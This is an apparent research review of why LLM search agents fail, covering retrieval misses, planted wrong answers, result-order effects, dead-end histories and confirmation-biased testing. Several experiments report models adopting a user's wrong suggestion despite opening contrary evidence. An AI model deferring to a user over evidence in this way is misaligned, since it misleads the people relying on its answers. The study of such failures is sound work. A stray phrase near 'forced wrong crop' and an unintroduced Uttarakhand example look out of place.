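Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran six agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. All six used the same search engine on the same 100,000 or so documents. People had marked which documents were sufficient to work out each answer. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a sufficient document and others didn't. The agents that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Both figures cover the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. But an agent that already suspects the right answer can write better queries, so some of the gap may come from what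 the agents already knew.

Failure to retrieve a sufficient document accounted for 52% to 64% of errors in five of the agents and 48% in Kimi K2.6. In more than half of these cases, the agent had found no relevant documents. Searching for longer rarely helped. Unsuccessful runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, but their last new piece of evidence came, on average, at most seven searches later than in successful runs. Either getting stuck on a wrong answer or never having a good lead would produce this pattern.

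In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a judge model the correct answer and all the queries from a run, and asked whether more than half of the searches pursued the same wrong answer. On 300 questions from BrowseComp, the original version of the benchmark, this was true of 6.7% to 9.7% of runs, depending on which of four agent designs they used with OpenAI's o3. The best design got 44% of the questions wrong, so this kind of fixation can explain at most 22% of its failures. The definition is strict, though, because a run that spent 40% of its searches on one wrong answer wouldn't count.

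More often, in 30.7% of runs, the same design retrieved pages containing the right answer but didn't give it. In one example, the answer was the Kenyan actor Nick Mutuma. The agent kept searching for Filipina actresses even when Mutuma's Wikipedia page appeared in the results.

Other estimates of where searches go wrong differ widely. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, attribute about 78% of BrowseComp failures to the exploration stage, before the agent has a reliable direction, but about 6% of failures on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. According to *SearchAuditor* (2026), agents failed to retrieve the decisive evidence in 22.8% of failures, and in the rest they mishandled the evidence they had. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the definitions. If an agent retrieves the right page while pursuing the wrong person, one scheme could count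 it as an exploration failure and the other as a failure to use evidence. The results also vary with how much agents search. In *SearchAuditor*, missing evidence caused 29% to 33% of failures in agents that searched little, and 16% to 19% in those that searched a lot.

### Planting a wrong answer

Studies of ordinary runs can't show whether an early wrong answer caused a run to fail, because a hard question makes both more likely. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, therefore planted the wrong start deliberately. They generated 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents of a sentence or two, and tested ten models. Because the people and events are invented, the models can't have learned the answers in training. The program that writes each document also records which answer that document supports. An agent can search by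 keyword, which returns up to three titles with short snippets, or open a document in full.

In one experiment, a search agent had to find out who wrote a certain book or record. Three documents from the time named the right author, and three later ones named someone else. In half of the trials, the user suggested a wrong author, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The agent could make up to eight tool calls.

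The table shows how often each model retrieved and opened at least one document supporting the right author, and how often it gave the suggested wrong answer after opening one. In each pair of percentages, the first is for trials without the wrong suggestion and the second is for trials with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved (%) | Opened (%) | Wrong after opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
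| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
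| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

The two GPT models lost the evidence at the retrieval stage. When Luna was given the wrong suggestion, the share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool matches words, so these queries mostly returned documents that supported the suggestion. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for support or just copying the name into its queries. A search engine that matches meaning might have returned more of the contrary documents. Queries built from attention carry the same risk when the model has already written a wrong name.

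Qwen3-Next lost the evidence mainly at the opening stage. The chance of opening a contrary document is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{opened}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{opened} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

With the suggestion, the retrieval rate fell from 0.755 to 0.66, and the chance that the agent opened what it had retrieved fell by about half, from 0.77 to 0.39. The chance of it doing both therefore fell from about 0.58 to about 0.26.

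GLM-5, Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened the contrary documents nearly as often as before, but gave the wrong answer more often after opening them. More searching wouldn't have helped much in these cases.

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, gave too many empty responses for a fair comparison. Anthropic made all three models with no detected loss, but it also made Haiku 4.5, which did show a loss, so the company's training doesn't guarantee resistance.

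Some of the lost accuracy may come from models deferring to the user rather than holding on to a hypothesis. When the user suggested the right author instead, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points. The largest gain was in Luna, the model that lost the most accuracy after a wrong suggestion.

### When the wrong document comes first

The order of search results can also start an agent off on a wrong answer. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu asked questions such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. The first page of results had one document supporting the right person, one supporting the wrong person and one irrelevant document. They swapped the two supporting documents and changed nothing else on the page.

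When the wrong document was at the top, wrong answers rose by 7.6 points in GLM-5, 26 in Opus 5, 45.5 in GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 in MiniMax M2.5. Nine models showed a clear effect. Fable 5's wrong answers rose by 9.6 points, but so many of its responses were missing that the true effect could be an increase or a decrease. GLM-5's increase was small partly because it declined to choose in 89% of trials.

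The order hardly mattered when Xiao and Yu gave the models all the evidence in full and no search tool. Only Qwen3-Next showed an effect, of 7.5 points. Searching itself may make agents sensitive to order, but the balance of evidence also differed. Each world had three documents for the right person and two for the wrong one. The agents had only three tool calls, so one that searched once could open two documents, often one for each side. Order may have decided the answer when the evidence was evenly split, but not when the models had all five documents and the right person had more support. Xiao and Yu treat the comparison as a reference point, not a matched test.

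The models also differed in what they did after opening the right document. Opus 5 opened it in 58 of the 200 trials where the document came second, and gave the wrong answer in none of those 58. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

The order of results also affects searches on real topics. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two models searched the studies behind 200 questions from systematic reviews. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. When supporting studies were listed first instead of opposing ones, the average score of the studies a model read changed by 0.24. That figure counts changes in either direction, so some of it is chance variation between runs, and it doesn't measure what the models concluded.

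### After a dead end

Xiao and Yu also tested whether earlier failed work keeps an agent from changing direction. In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A chain of four documents leads to the answer, while a different chain leads through the organising committee to an unrelated company. They added ten invented searches along the wrong chain to the agent's history, told the agent to continue, and gave it twelve more tool calls. They counted the agent as having changed strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right chain.

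With no history, Qwen3-Next always searched the right chain. It did so in 87% of trials after ten neutral searches, and in 23.5% after a dead end of about the same total length. The dead end therefore lowered the rate by 63.5 points compared with the neutral history. In seven other models, it lowered the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 points on the same comparison, and in MiniMax M2.5 it had no effect. Fable 5 wasn't tested because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.

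In people, the sunk-cost effect comes partly from feeling responsible for their own past choices. But the agents showed no detectable difference in how often they changed strategy, whether the dead end was described as their own work or as another assistant's notes. They may simply have been continuing the pattern of searches in their context.

An invented history may still differ from a real one. In a further test, Xiao and Yu left the history empty and made the search tool favour the dead end for the first five searches, so that the agent followed it on its own. Qwen3-Next stopped before a sixth search in 175 of 200 trials, and it found the right chain in 24 of the other 25. Those 25 trials may not be typical, but Qwen3-Next's main problem in this test was stopping too soon, which the invented history had not revealed.

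### Choosing tests that can only confirm

An agent can also keep a wrong answer because of what it chooses to check. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) studied this with a game adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers and learns whether they fit.

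Suppose the first numbers are 79, 43 and 31, the hidden rule is "all positive", and the model guesses "all prime". If it tests 5, 7 and 11, the answer is yes, as both rules predict, so the model learns nothing. If it tests 4, 6 and 8, which break its own guess, the answer is also yes, and the guess must be wrong. The researchers measured how often models chose each kind of test:

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\text{number of tests that break the current guess}}{\text{number of tests that fit it}}$$

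A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of both. All eleven models had lower ratios, from 0.14 to 0.72. The eleven include three Qwen models counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, but a model can also improve without a higher ratio. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

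A test that fits the guess can still disprove it if the true rule is narrower than the guess. If the hidden rule is "all prime" and the model guesses "all positive", then 4, 6 and 8 fit the guess but get a "no", which disproves it. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, so confirming tests are less useful in their game than in some real problems.

Two instructions borrowed from psychology helped. One was to take a property of the model's last test and try the opposite. The other was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. In the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. The five that did not gained about six points from the instruction to try opposites and lost about six when they had to track two rules.

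The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on its own tests from games with the opposites instruction. After this training, it solved 60% of problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, within six attempts, up from 33%. But the researchers told the model each time its answer was wrong, and search agents rarely get that feedback.

If an agent suspects that Maren Corvane wrote a book and searches for that name, a keyword engine will mostly return pages that mention Corvane. A query about the book alone could still turn up another author.

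### When the first answer is the agent's own

In the number game, the model makes its own guesses, but most of the evidence about search comes from tests where researchers planted an answer. Xiao and Yu did have models state their own hypothesis before searching. The changes in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and the only clear effect was a gain in GLM-5.

Agents may still hold on to answers they come up with themselves. In a fictional world, a model has no basis for a first guess, so it has little reason to keep it. On a real question, the first answer comes from what the model remembers or how it reads the clues. If it misreads a clue, the same mistake can affect which pages look relevant and what they seem to mean. GLM 5.1 came up with Uttarakhand itself, and the other clues seemed to fit because it had already misread one. A planted answer doesn't come from the model's own judgement,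 so it may be easier to drop, like a forced wrong crop.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a user's suggestion carries authority that a model's own guess may not have. Planted answers therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on how firmly agents hold their own answers. We also can't use them to estimate how often agents start out wrong, because the researchers decide that. The invented documents also state each fact plainly, so agents have little chance to misread them.

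Zhou and colleagues measured how many of an agent's queries investigated a specific candidate answer and how often the agent switched between directions. On BrowseComp, agents that investigated specific candidates but rarely switched succeeded 25% of the time. Agents that switched often but had no specific candidates succeeded 26% of the time, and agents that did both succeeded most often. These results fit the idea that agents get stuck on a candidate, but the agents chose their own directions, so the difficulty of the question could have influenced both how they searched and whether they succeeded.

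An internal signal could in principle reveal when an agent has settled on an answer. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and compared the runs' hidden states at the fourth step. On questions where the states were more similar, the runs also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35), though much of this was because they had retrieved the same text. More importantly, similarity didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 on questions the agent nearly always got right and 0.93 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer. A monitor based on this signal could therefore detect that an agent has settled, but not whether it should reconsider.

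### Asking for contrary evidence

The simplest remedy is to give the agent an instruction. Xiao and Yu tested two instructions, both in trials where the user made a wrong suggestion. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, in accuracy and in how often the agent opened a document supporting the right author.

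| Model | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Opening | Read both sides: accuracy | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

In every model that improved, seeking contrary evidence worked better than reading both sides. This makes sense for Luna and Sol, because their searches often didn't show the right author, so these models had no second side to read.

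GLM-5 opened the contrary documents even without the instruction, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used them. Its accuracy rose by 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 points it had lost to the wrong suggestion, so the instruction probably did more than cancel the suggestion. MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence but became less accurate, and the experiment doesn't explain why. Opening rates therefore can't be used to measure whether such an instruction works.

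Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and they tried the instructions only when the user's suggestion was wrong. If the user is right, the same instruction makes the agent look for documents that support the wrong author, and every world contained three of them. Nobody has measured how much harm this does here.

Another approach is to undo early conclusions. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a control layer that blocks risky conclusions and takes back those that new evidence contradicts. In one test, the researchers ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and started GPT-4o from the least plausible. Without the control layer, later evidence invalidated 46.4% of the conclusions the agent had accepted. The control layer lowered that share by 26.2 percentage points.

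Zhou and colleagues try to prevent this problem with HypoSearch, a system that has a model list up to five hypotheses at the start, runs a separate short search from each, and compares the evidence before answering. The searches don't share findings, and each can abandon its hypothesis. On a small set of BrowseComp questions, HypoSearch raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%.

Most of that gain seems to come from starting several times, regardless of the hypotheses. Five ordinary runs reached 58.3% when the system kept the answer the model was most confident in. The published scores are consistent with a set of 60 questions, in which case the two methods differ by one question. HypoSearch's clearer advantage is that it uses fewer tool calls, about 133 per question with Kimi K2.5, compared with about 205 for five full runs.
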